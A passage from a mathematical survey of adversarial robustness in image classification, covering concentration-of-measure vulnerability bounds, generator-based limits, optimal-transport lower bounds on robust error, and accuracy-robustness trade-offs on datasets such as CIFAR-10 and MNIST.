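The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) here. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected the exponent to −πε² in 2026 by following the proof in the original paper's appendix, and a summary of the work on a University of Maryland web page has the same exponent. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of ε = 1.74. At that distance, if the class is evenly spread, at most seven points in a million are safe under the correct bound, compared with one in two billion under the misprinted one.

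The dimension D does not appear in the bound, but distances between points grow with D, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to them. Two random points in the cube are typically √(D/6) apart, which is 22.6 for D = 3,072, so a perturbation of length 1.74 is about 8% of that distance. For adversaries who may change b coordinates by any amount, Talagrand's method gives the bound 1 − 2U · exp(−b²/D). For an evenly spread class, changing 200 of the 3,072 values is then enough to attack all but about four points in a million.

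Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to adversaries who want a specific wrong label. If every label covers at least a share v of the cube, reaching the chosen label takes an extra ℓ2 distance of about √(ln(1/v)/π). For v = 1/1000, this extra distance is 1.5 in any dimension, so it becomes negligible as typical distances grow. In their experiments, aiming for a chosen label multiplied the mean squared change to an image by 2.2 to 3.9 on average.

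### Why the cube theorem is weak for ℓ∞

The formula is the same under the ℓ∞ norm, but the radii of interest are much smaller. At ε = 8/255 the bound is negative even for an evenly spread class, and it stays negative until ε reaches about 0.15, or 38/255.

A better proof would not improve the ℓ∞ bound much. Suppose a classifier assigns one label if a single colour value is above 0.5 and another if it is below. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 8/255 can change the label only if that value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which holds for 6.3% of the cube in any dimension. Each half of the cube expands by almost exactly the minimum the inequality allows. An ℓ2 adversary with radius 1.74 can change the label everywhere, because it can apply the whole perturbation to that one value.

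The result is a little stronger for a label that covers a small part of the cube, because points in a small set lie closer to its border. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class is spread evenly over exactly a thousandth of the cube, a sharper form of the bound guarantees that about 24% of its points are vulnerable at ε = 8/255.

On the sphere, the bound also holds for ℓ∞ with the same ε, because the ℓ∞ distance between two points is never more than the distance along the surface. The ℓ∞ bound is weaker than it sounds, because when D = 3,072, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary change every coordinate by more than five times its usual size.

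### Enlarging an image changes no limit

If U stays fixed, the sphere bound gets stronger as the dimension D grows, which suggests that large images are harder to classify robustly than small ones. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with enlarged MNIST digits. They replaced every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b² without adding information.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" proves that enlarging images by turning each pixel into a b × b block of identical pixels only rescales the limit on robustness. If an adversary with ℓ2 radius ε can fool every classifier on a share p of the small images, then an adversary with radius bε can fool every classifier on at least a share p of the large ones. The converse also holds.

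For one direction, any classifier for large images can also classify small ones if each is enlarged first. By assumption, perturbations of length ε fool the resulting small-image classifier on a share p of images. Enlarging repeats each pixel's change b² times, so the perturbation that reaches the large-image classifier has length bε. For the other direction, any classifier for small images can also classify large ones if each block is averaged first. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε to length ε or less.

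The large image is also b times as long as the small one, so the perturbation needed is the same fraction of the image's length. In the cube theorem, the density peak of the enlarged digits grows fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger radius.

Networks trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool as the digit images grew. With adversarial training, the radius needed to fool them doubled when the images went from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56, and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The scaling alone is weak evidence for this, since a network whose radius was any constant fraction of the limit would scale the same way.

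Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (D = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool with either kind of training. They attributed part of the gap to the data. Neighbouring pixels are less closely correlated in photographs than in digits, so the distribution of photographs should be more spread out and have a lower density peak. However, they did not measure the peak, and the estimates of CIFAR-10's concentration function allowed for much more robust classifiers, at least under the ℓ∞ norm.

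### Ways around the sphere and cube theorems

Shafahi and colleagues listed several ways in which a real task could escape their theorems:

- The density peak may be enormous. If the images of a class lie on a thin surface inside the cube, the class has no volume and U is infinite.
- The classifier may be able to answer "I don't know". Its ordinary labels could then cover very little of the cube, though an adversary could still make it useless by pushing images into the region where it declines to answer.
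- A program may reduce the dimension of the images before classifying them, for example by compressing them. This helps if it does not raise the density peak much or lose accuracy.
- Adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute.

They replied to the thin-surface case that an adversary can first add random noise to each pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then attack the noisy image. The noise makes the density peak finite, but the peak can still be very large. Noise of up to ±8/255 spreads each value over an interval of length 0.063, about a sixteenth of its range. Around a surface with few dimensions, the peak would still be roughly 16^D. The cube bound would then give no guarantee unless ε were above 50, which is close to the length of the cube's longest diagonal, 55.

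### Images from a smooth generator

If images lie on a thin surface, a theorem needs another way to express that they are spread out. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator makes the images. A generator is a function g that turns a list of k standard normal random numbers into an image. Many image-generating networks work this way, with k much smaller than D.

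The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest version, it has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the random numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the generated images, then the share of images whose label an adversary can change with a perturbation of size ε is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/(2L²)).

To prove this, Fawzi and colleagues grouped the lists of random numbers by the label the classifier gives to the image each list produces. This divides a Gaussian space into regions, and by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most points in each region lie close to another region. A step of length ε/L across a border in that space changes the image by at most ε. The proof uses neither the image's dimension D nor the true labels.

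At ε = 2L, an adversary can change the label of at least 83% of images. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of a typical image. If the images are scaled to the same typical length as the lists of random numbers, this length is about √k. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 2L is then a fifth as long as a typical image for k = 100, and a fiftieth as long for k = 10,000.

By this measure, the best classifier divides the space of random numbers with a flat border. Fawzi and colleagues contrasted it with a checkerboard classifier, which divides the space into cubes of side 1 with alternating labels. For k = 100, at least 95% of points on the checkerboard lie within 0.03 of the other label, compared with 2.4% for a flat border through the centre. A classifier with many scattered regions can therefore be much more fragile than the theorem requires.

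The adversarial examples in this proof are images that the generator can make. Letting the adversary use any perturbation would strengthen the limit by at most a factor of two, because any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the closest image the generator can make and then classify that image. If a perturbation of length r takes a generated image x to x′, the closest generated image to x′ lies within r of x′, since x is one of the candidates, and so within 2r of x. To change the modified classifier's answer, an adversary therefore needs a perturbation at least half as long as the shortest one that leads from x to a generated image with a different label.

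The same method explains why one perturbation often fools several networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the generated images, and no label is too common, a single perturbation changes both classifiers' outputs for all but a fraction √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/(2L²)) + 2δ of the images.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with trained networks, using a generator with k = 100 for each of two datasets. The table shows what size of perturbation is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, measured as a share of an image's typical length. No classifier can raise this size above the theorem's limit.

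| Data | Limit from the theorem | Networks, perturbed image must be one the generator can make | Networks, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 36% | 3.1–3.3% | 0.4–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.5–0.8% | 0.02–0.2% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network, which was adversarially trained, had only a fiftieth of the robustness to arbitrary perturbations that the limit allows, so the limit does not rule out far more robust classifiers. Part of the gap may come from the estimate of the generator's smoothness, which has to allow for places where the generator changes quickly. Fawzi and colleagues also measured perturbations to the generator's random numbers instead of the image, which removes the generator's smoothness from the calculation. By that measure, the networks came within a factor of about three of the limit on SVHN and four to seven on CIFAR-10.

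### What smoothness costs

A smooth generator cannot easily make classes that are far apart. Gaussian random numbers fill their space without gaps, so a generator that turns them into two separate clusters has to stretch some part of that space over the gap. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how much stretching this takes. If the data are an even mixture of two round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance s apart, then

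L ≥ σ · exp(s²/(8σ²)).

With σ = 1 and s = 6, the generator's Lipschitz constant L must be at least 90. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues then guarantees that 83% of points are vulnerable only if ε is at least 180, which is 30 times the distance between the centres. Yet a flat border halfway between these clusters gives a standard error of 0.13% and a robust error of 2.3% at ε = 1, in any dimension. The theorem doesn't rule out this classifier because the gap between the clusters that makes it robust also makes L large.

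If the classes are completely disconnected, no generator with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce them. The general version of the theorem allows discontinuous generators, but it gives no guarantee for perturbations smaller than the largest jump. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) instead uses a separate generator for each class, so the generators need not stretch across the gaps between classes. The resulting limit on intrinsic robustness depends mainly on the ratio of ε to the largest local Lipschitz constant, but it covers only classifiers with some error on unperturbed inputs.

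Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small steps, do not make the vulnerability theorem any stronger for separated classes. The theorem's L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole chain of steps, and the lower bound on L applies to that whole chain. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models reproduced separate clusters well even though the network that guides each step had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. The whole chain can still have a large constant because stretching multiplies from one step to the next.

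Fawzi and colleagues concluded from their theorem that if human vision resists small perturbations, a smooth generator with very many random inputs cannot accurately model natural images. Their generators with k = 100 were consistent with robust human vision, because the theorem's limits on robustness for them were high enough to allow it.

### When a robust classifier can exist

The contrapositive of the sphere theorem gives a necessary condition for robust classification. If most points of class c are safe and label c covers at most half of the sphere, those points lie in a tiny fraction of the surface. The class must therefore be localized, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume.

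Pal and colleagues proved a requirement of this kind for data in a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 under the ℓ2 norm. If some classifier has robust error at most δ at radius ε, then at least one class falls, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a set of volume at most C · exp(−εD), where C is the volume of the region that gets that class's label. The proof removes from that region every point within ε of its border. The remaining set contains every point in the region whose label can't be changed by a perturbation of size ε. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of an expanded set, the remaining set has at most (1 − ε)^D times the original volume. If there are K equally common classes, each must fall in such a small set with probability at least 1 − Kδ.

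Much of the theorem follows from Pal and colleagues' assumption that no data lie near the edge of the ball, which ensures that an adversary can never push an input out of it. If all data lie at least ε from the edge, they lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is (1 − ε)^D times that of the whole ball. Every class is therefore localized regardless of the classifier. The theorem adds only that the relevant volume is a fraction of the label's own region instead of the whole ball.

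The assumption cannot simply be dropped. Suppose that 95% of the data are dogs and 5% are cats, and that both classes are spread evenly over the whole ball. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% at every radius, even though neither class is localized. Photographs can also violate the assumption, since any pure black or white pixel puts an image on the edge of the cube. The sphere theorem avoids this problem because a sphere has no edge, but it requires less localization, with a rate of about ε²/2 per dimension instead of ε.

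Localization is not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also separated. Suppose that each class has a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error at most δ + γ. It gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. A point in its class's set that lies more than 2ε from the other sets keeps its label under any perturbation of length at most ε, because it stays within ε of its own set and more than ε from the others.

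This proof relies on the separation between the sets, not their volume. In high dimension, the sphere theorem implies that well-separated classes are mostly small.

Pal and colleagues gave an example in which the sphere bound fails completely. Class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of a pole, with every angle from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. Because so little of the sphere's surface is near the pole, the density grows without bound toward it. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. A classifier with its border at angle 0.1 makes no mistakes. An adversary with radius ε = 0.01 can push the tenth of class 1 closest to the border across it, but almost none of class 2, which lies mostly near the equator, so the robust error is about 5%.

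This border is a poor choice in high dimension. For D = 3,072, moving it to an angle of 0.8 puts it in the nearly empty zone between the pole and the equator. The classifier then mislabels almost nothing and withstands nearly every perturbation up to ε = 0.6, which is 60 times as large.

Pal and colleagues argued that classes of photographs are separated, because slightly changing a picture of a dog does not produce a picture of a cat. They also noted that the sets involved may be too complicated for a learner to find.

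### How much of the cube do photographs fill?

The 2026 resolution study used three image collections: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 kinds of food; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten programs generated a picture.

To estimate the volume of a class at a given image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put a box around all its images, with sides along their principal components, and multiplied the lengths of the sides. From this they calculated a decay rate,

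λ = −ln(volume)/D.

A rate of 0.80 means that the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−0.80), or about 0.45. The volume falls exponentially as D grows if λ stays constant, and faster if λ rises.

A box has no volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, and each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand original images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 versions per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The table gives the average rate across classes. Its last column shows how much the shortage of samples alone would add to λ if the data were 30,000 independent Gaussian points.

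| Image size | D | Samples per dimension | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB | Added by sampling (Gaussian case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 9.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 4.3 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 0.06 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 2.4 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 | 0.12 |
| 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 1.1 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 0.39 |

Sampling matters because principal components are fitted to the sample. With barely more images than dimensions, the sampled images hardly vary in some directions, even if new images of the same class would, so the box is too thin in those directions. For Gaussian data, a standard formula for the determinant of a sample covariance matrix gives the size of this effect, which does not depend on the coordinates' true variances or correlations.

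By this calculation, the falling number of samples per dimension would account for about 0.37 of the 2.11 rise in VegSeed's rate, and for about a quarter of the rise in each of the other collections. The real effect is probably larger, because the images are not independent. VegSeed has 300 originals per class, with about 100 versions of each. The evidence that volume shrinks faster than exponentially is therefore weaker than it appears from the raw numbers.

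Much of the shrinkage also has nothing to do with classes. At 96 × 96, a box around the whole VegSeed collection has a rate of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for the average class. Photographs in general fill little of the cube, partly because neighbouring pixels are similar and become more so at higher resolution. The rates do not measure whether the classes are separated, so they do not establish that a robust classifier exists.

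They do show that the cube theorem gives no useful bound for these images. A class that fits in a box of volume e^(−λD) has a peak density of at least e^(λD), so the bound is positive only if πε² exceeds roughly λD. At 32 × 32, with λ = 0.80, this requires an ℓ2 radius of about 28, or a typical change of 0.5 to every colour value, which is enough to turn any image gray. Successful attacks in the study typically had a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. For the theorem to explain an attack at the top of that range, λ would have to be about 0.0003, which is some 2,500 times smaller than the estimate, and no plausible sampling error at 32 × 32 is that large.

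### Attacks get easier at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks trained on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The networks had four designs, each with no defense, adversarial training, or one of two programs that clean up an image before classification. For each network, they found the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network for each image collection and size.

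| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, but the length of the images rose by a factor of about 6.25. The attacks therefore got easier relative to the length of the image, and a theorem about a fixed ℓ2 radius would not show this.

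The averaging argument for enlarged digits suggests that the networks are responsible, not the geometry of the data. A classifier for 64 × 64 images also works on 256 × 256 images if a program first averages each 4 × 4 block. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier is at least as hard to fool per pixel as the small one. This holds for real photographs as well as for enlarged digits, provided that the small images are block averages of the large ones. (The study used a slightly different method of shrinking.)

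The best possible robustness per pixel therefore cannot fall as resolution rises, if the accuracy achievable at low resolution is enough. On VegSeed, the most robust 64 × 64 network withstood a mean squared change about nine times as large as the most robust 256 × 256 network did. The networks trained on larger images were usually more accurate, so they may have relied on fine detail that is easy to disturb, but the geometry of the data did not make this unavoidable.

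## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

The sphere and cube theorems derive vulnerability from how widely a class spreads, and they give no useful bound for photographs. A more direct method compares pairs of examples with different labels. If an adversary can make the two examples identical, every classifier fails on at least one of them. For a finite dataset with two classes, this method gives the exact lowest robust error, or floor, that any classifier can reach at a given radius. The method uses the corrupted-instance definition, so the floor can be high even when some classifier has no standard error.

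### Counting conflicts

The ε-ball of an example contains every point within distance ε of it. If the ε-balls of a cat image and a dog image meet, the adversary can move both images to the same point, where the classifier can output only one label. Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, two balls meet exactly when the examples are at most 2ε apart. Two examples conflict if their balls meet and their labels differ, and a conflict graph has an edge between every two conflicting examples.

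Suppose cats lie at positions 1, 2 and 6 on a line, and dogs at 3, 4 and 9. With no adversary, a classifier can label all six correctly. The table shows what happens as ε grows.

| ε | Conflicting pairs (cat–dog) | Most pairs with no shared example | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2–3 | 1 | 17% |
| 1 | 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 6–4 | 2 | 33% |
| 1.5 | all except 1–9 and 2–9 | 3 | 50% |

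The third column matters more than the number of conflicts. At ε = 1 there are four conflicts, but they all involve the dog at 3 or the dog at 4, so a classifier that gets those two dogs wrong can get everything else right. For example, it can answer "cat" below 7.5 and "dog" above. No classifier can make fewer mistakes, because the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 share no example and any classifier makes at least one mistake on each pair.

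A matching is a set of conflicting pairs that share no examples. By König's theorem, the largest matching in a two-class conflict graph has the same size as the smallest set of examples that includes at least one from every conflicting pair. A classifier can misclassify the examples in that smallest set and still classify the rest correctly under every attack. The lowest robust error on n equally weighted examples is therefore M/n, where M is the size of the largest matching.

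Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this to continuous distributions. Suppose that two classes are equally common. Pair the probability of one class with the probability of the other in any way, at a cost of 1 per unit paired across a distance greater than 2ε and nothing otherwise. If C is the lowest possible total cost, the floor is

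(1 − C)/2.

In the six-point example at ε = 1, two of the three cats can be paired with dogs at zero cost, so C = 1/3 and the lowest possible robust error is again 1/3. At ε = 0, the formula gives the lowest possible standard error.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, expressed the same cost through expanding sets:

C = sup { P₁(U) − P₂(U₂ε) },

where P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of the two classes, U ranges over closed sets, and U₂ε is the 2ε-expansion of U. The floor is low if some region holds most of class 1 and its expansion holds little of class 2. Pydi and Jog found this formula independently for adversaries with a distance limit. Dohmatob's version also covers other attacks, such as erasing pixels, although for some of them the transport cost gives only a lower bound on the floor.

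### Two Gaussian classes

The floor has a closed form when two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with centres μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Under the ℓ2 norm it is

Φ(ε − ‖μ‖),

up to ε = ‖μ‖, which is half the distance between the centres. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the floor is 2.3% without an adversary, 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2, in any dimension.

The lower bound follows from an adversary that shifts every point by ε towards the other class's centre. The shifted classes are still Gaussian, but their centres are closer together, and no classifier can separate them with an error below Φ(ε − ‖μ‖). A flat boundary halfway between the original centres has exactly this robust error, so the bound is tight.

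An ℓ∞ adversary can instead shrink every coordinate of μ by ε, or to zero if the coordinate is smaller than ε. The floor becomes

Φ(−√(Σ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)²)).

Weak coordinates that were useful without an adversary then no longer help the classifier. For example, suppose D = 3,072, the first coordinate of μ is 2, and every other coordinate is 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can erase the class difference in all the weak coordinates.

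| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights every coordinate by its mean μᵢ | 0.03% | 87% |
| Uses only the first coordinate | 2.3% | 2.9% |

The first classifier has the lowest possible standard error and the second has the lowest possible robust error, but no classifier achieves both. In the ℓ2 example, by contrast, one classifier is best at every radius. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal attributed the conflict between standard and robust error to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the shape of the data.

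### More than two classes

With three or more classes, looking at pairs is no longer enough. Suppose the data consist of one cat, one dog and one horse, equally common and each at ℓ2 distance 2 from the others. Any two of their balls of radius ε meet at ε = 1, but all three share a point only when ε reaches about 1.15.

Between these radii, a classifier that always gives the same answer at the same point can be right on only one example, because every pair conflicts. A classifier can do better by choosing "cat" or "dog" with equal probability where the cat's and dog's balls meet, and doing the same for the other pairs. If the adversary has to choose a perturbation before the random draw, this classifier is right half the time on every example, so the lowest robust error is 50%. Once all three balls share a point, the lowest robust error rises to 67%. With only two classes, randomizing cannot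 lower this error.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, turned this reasoning into a linear program. Write q for the probability that the classifier is right on an example under the worst allowed perturbation. For every group of examples from different classes whose balls share a point, the values of q can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point do. The floor is 1 minus the highest average q that satisfies all these limits. (In the published three-class example, the formulas labelled as loss actually give accuracy.)

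The number of groups grows very quickly, so Dai and colleagues often used only pairs or triples. Leaving out larger groups removes constraints, so the calculated floor may be lower than the true one but never higher. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 3, including 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four did not change the result. At radius 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs and nearly three hours with triples. Dai and colleagues also computed an upper bound by constructing large sets of examples without conflicts. At small radii, it nearly matched the lower bound from pairs.

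### Floors for other losses

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label, rather than on the error rate. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) computed the lowest value this loss can reach under attack when there are two classes. The constraints on q stay the same, but the program now minimizes the average of −ln q.

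For the six points at ε = 1, the best solution gives q = 0.6 to each cat, 0.4 to the dogs at 3 and 4, and 1 to the dog at 9. The average loss is 0.56. Cross-entropy is very large for a confident mistake, so the best solution keeps q well above 0 for the dogs at 3 and 4. Choosing the likelier answer at each point still gives the minimum robust error of 33%.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, October 2025) extended these floors to many classes and any convex loss. It also covers adversaries whose penalty grows with the size of the perturbation. For a fixed radius and cross-entropy, the floor is again the minimum average of −ln q under the same group limits.

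They also showed how to use an easier calculation when the exact one is too slow. Since 1 − q is never greater than −ln q, the lowest possible error is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, though often a weak one. A family of losses between the two gives progressively tighter bounds. García Trillos and García Trillos tested this on 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. At large ℓ∞ radii, their solver did not converge for cross-entropy, but it did for an intermediate loss, which gave a tighter bound than the lowest possible error.

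### Floors for image datasets

In 2019, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal computed lower bounds on robust error for classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, using 2,000 training images per class. The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the lower bound for cats and horses stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius of 8/255. For the other two datasets, it was almost always zero below 0.5, the radius at which an adversary can turn any image gray.

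For the ℓ2 norm, the 2021 study used 5,000 images per class. The lower bound on cross-entropy loss stayed at zero up to a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 1.74, well below 4, so the training images would allow a perfectly robust classifier at that radius.

Networks of the time were far from this. The table's figures for two classes come from attacks on adversarially trained networks, so the true robust errors may be higher. The figures for ten classes come from the best networks with proofs of robustness that Dai and colleagues found on a public leaderboard. Every image without a proof counts as an error in these figures, so the true robust errors may be lower.

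| Data | ℓ2 radius | Floor on training images | Error of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | 1.0 | 0% | just under 50% (test images) |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | 2.0 | 0% | over 50% (test images) |
| MNIST, ten digits | 1.52 | about 0% | 27% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 2.0 | about 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

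Always answering "cat" would give a robust error of 50% on the two-class task, so even at radius 1 the networks barely beat a constant answer. Yet at that radius their loss on attacked training images had fallen to zero, so their robustness on the training set did not carry over to new images. At larger radii, training failed even on the training set. The 2019 study found that training stopped converging beyond about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

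The gap was smaller for cross-entropy. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 5, the floor was 0.401, and an adversarially trained 18-layer network had a loss of 0.451 on attacked training images. A 50-layer network had a measured loss of 0.387, below the floor. No classifier can have a worst-case loss below the floor on the same images, so a measured loss below it means the attack was probably too weak to find some of the most harmful perturbations.

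Conflicts are concentrated in a few pairs of classes. Dai and colleagues found the highest two-class floors for 4 against 9 and 7 against 9 on MNIST at radius 3, and for birds against deer on CIFAR-10 at radius 4. These floors depend on distances between pixel values, so the most conflicted classes need not be the ones people find hardest to tell apart.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the six-point example at ε = 1, a classifier with no standard error must answer "cat" at 2 and "dog" at 3. An adversary can move either example onto the other, so the classifier fails on both. It also fails on either the dog at 4 or the cat at 6, since the adversary can move both to 5. Its robust error is therefore at least 50%, compared with a floor of 33%. A classifier can reach the floor only by answering "cat" at 3, which is wrong even without an attack.

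This trade-off disappears if the classes are far enough apart. If any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest example has no standard error and no robust error at any radius below r. A perturbed input stays closer to its own class than to any other, as in Pal and colleagues' result for separated classes.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, applied this argument to images. They measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found them much larger than robustness to typical perturbations requires. They concluded that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these datasets, and demonstrated this on some of them by training neural networks that achieved both. Dai and colleagues also found large distances. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest image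 of another class ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 across the MNIST digits and from 8.2 to 10.9 across the CIFAR-10 classes. However, the separation argument requires every pair of images from different classes to be far apart, and a large average doesn't rule out a few close pairs.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a distribution on which accuracy and robustness do conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Every other coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Each of these other coordinates is only weakly correlated with the label, but a classifier that combines them can predict it almost perfectly.

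With 3,071 weak coordinates and η = 0.054, the sign of their sum is wrong 0.13% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η, or about 0.11, can shift every weak coordinate by −2ηy, which changes its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and the sign of their sum is wrong 99.87% of the time. If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is wrong 5% of the time with or without this attack.

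No cleverer combination avoids the conflict. A classifier with standard error δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p),

for p of at least one half. The reason is that an attacked input usually has a first coordinate that points to the true label and weak coordinates that point to the opposite one. The same combination also occurs without an attack, in 5% of inputs from the opposite class, where the weak coordinates are right. A very accurate classifier must trust the weak coordinates on those rare inputs, so it gives the wrong answer on the attacked ones. With p = 0.95, a standard error of 1% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

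This argument applies only if a small perturbation can turn ordinary inputs of one class into inputs that look like ordinary members of the other. If the classes are separated by more than 2ε, no perturbation of size ε can do this, so accuracy and robustness cannot conflict. Even then, the nearest-class rule requires knowing where all possible examples lie, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the existence of a robust classifier does not imply that a learner can find it.

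### From a sample to the whole distribution

The measured distances and floors describe finite sets of images, but the separation argument requires the classes to be separated across the whole distribution. In high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even if the underlying classes overlap heavily.

If two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres only 2 apart, every classifier has a standard error of at least 16%, and the lowest possible robust error at ℓ2 radius 1 is 50%. In a sample of 5,000 examples from each class, however, random variation across thousands of coordinates puts examples of opposite classes about 78 apart, and even the closest of the 25 million pairs are about 73 apart. The sample therefore has no conflicts until ε reaches about 36, so the lowest robust error computed from it is zero at radii where the true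 minimum is 50%.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing the exact lowest robust error for Gaussian data with the lowest robust errors computed from samples. The gap was small in 2 dimensions and much larger in 100. They warned that the values computed from samples need careful interpretation, especially when the samples are small.

In a sample of 5,000 examples per class from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the closest examples with different labels would typically be about 3.9 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, 18 times the distance of 2ε at which they would conflict. Yet the lowest robust error any classifier can reach at this radius is 5%, and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is severe, even though the sample would suggest that the two are compatible. Separation between training images therefore cannot rule out such a trade-off for photographs.

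The floor computed from a sample is, on average, no higher than the true one, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution. The sample's floor also tends to rise as the sample grows and more examples lie close together. Dai and colleagues' floors for the digits 1, 4 and 7 follow this pattern.

| ℓ2 radius | 1,000 training images per digit | Full training set | Test set (about 1,000 per digit) |
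|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% | 21.8% |

The full training set has about six times as many images of these digits. Its floor at radius 2 is more than twice the smaller sample's, so the floor has not levelled off as the sample grows. A floor well above zero on a large sample is good evidence that the classes really conflict at that radius, while a floor of zero shows only that some classifier could fit those examples robustly.

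An upper bound on the lowest possible robust error has to come from a classifier's performance on new data. If a network has a proven robust error of 60% on a representative test set, the minimum is at most 60%, apart from sampling error. For CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 1, given the conflict graph and the best certified network in Dai and colleagues' comparison, the minimum could therefore be almost any value from 0% to 60%. Human vision suggests that it is near the bottom of this range, but the distances between training images do not prove it.

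## Extra samples needed when the data are Gaussian

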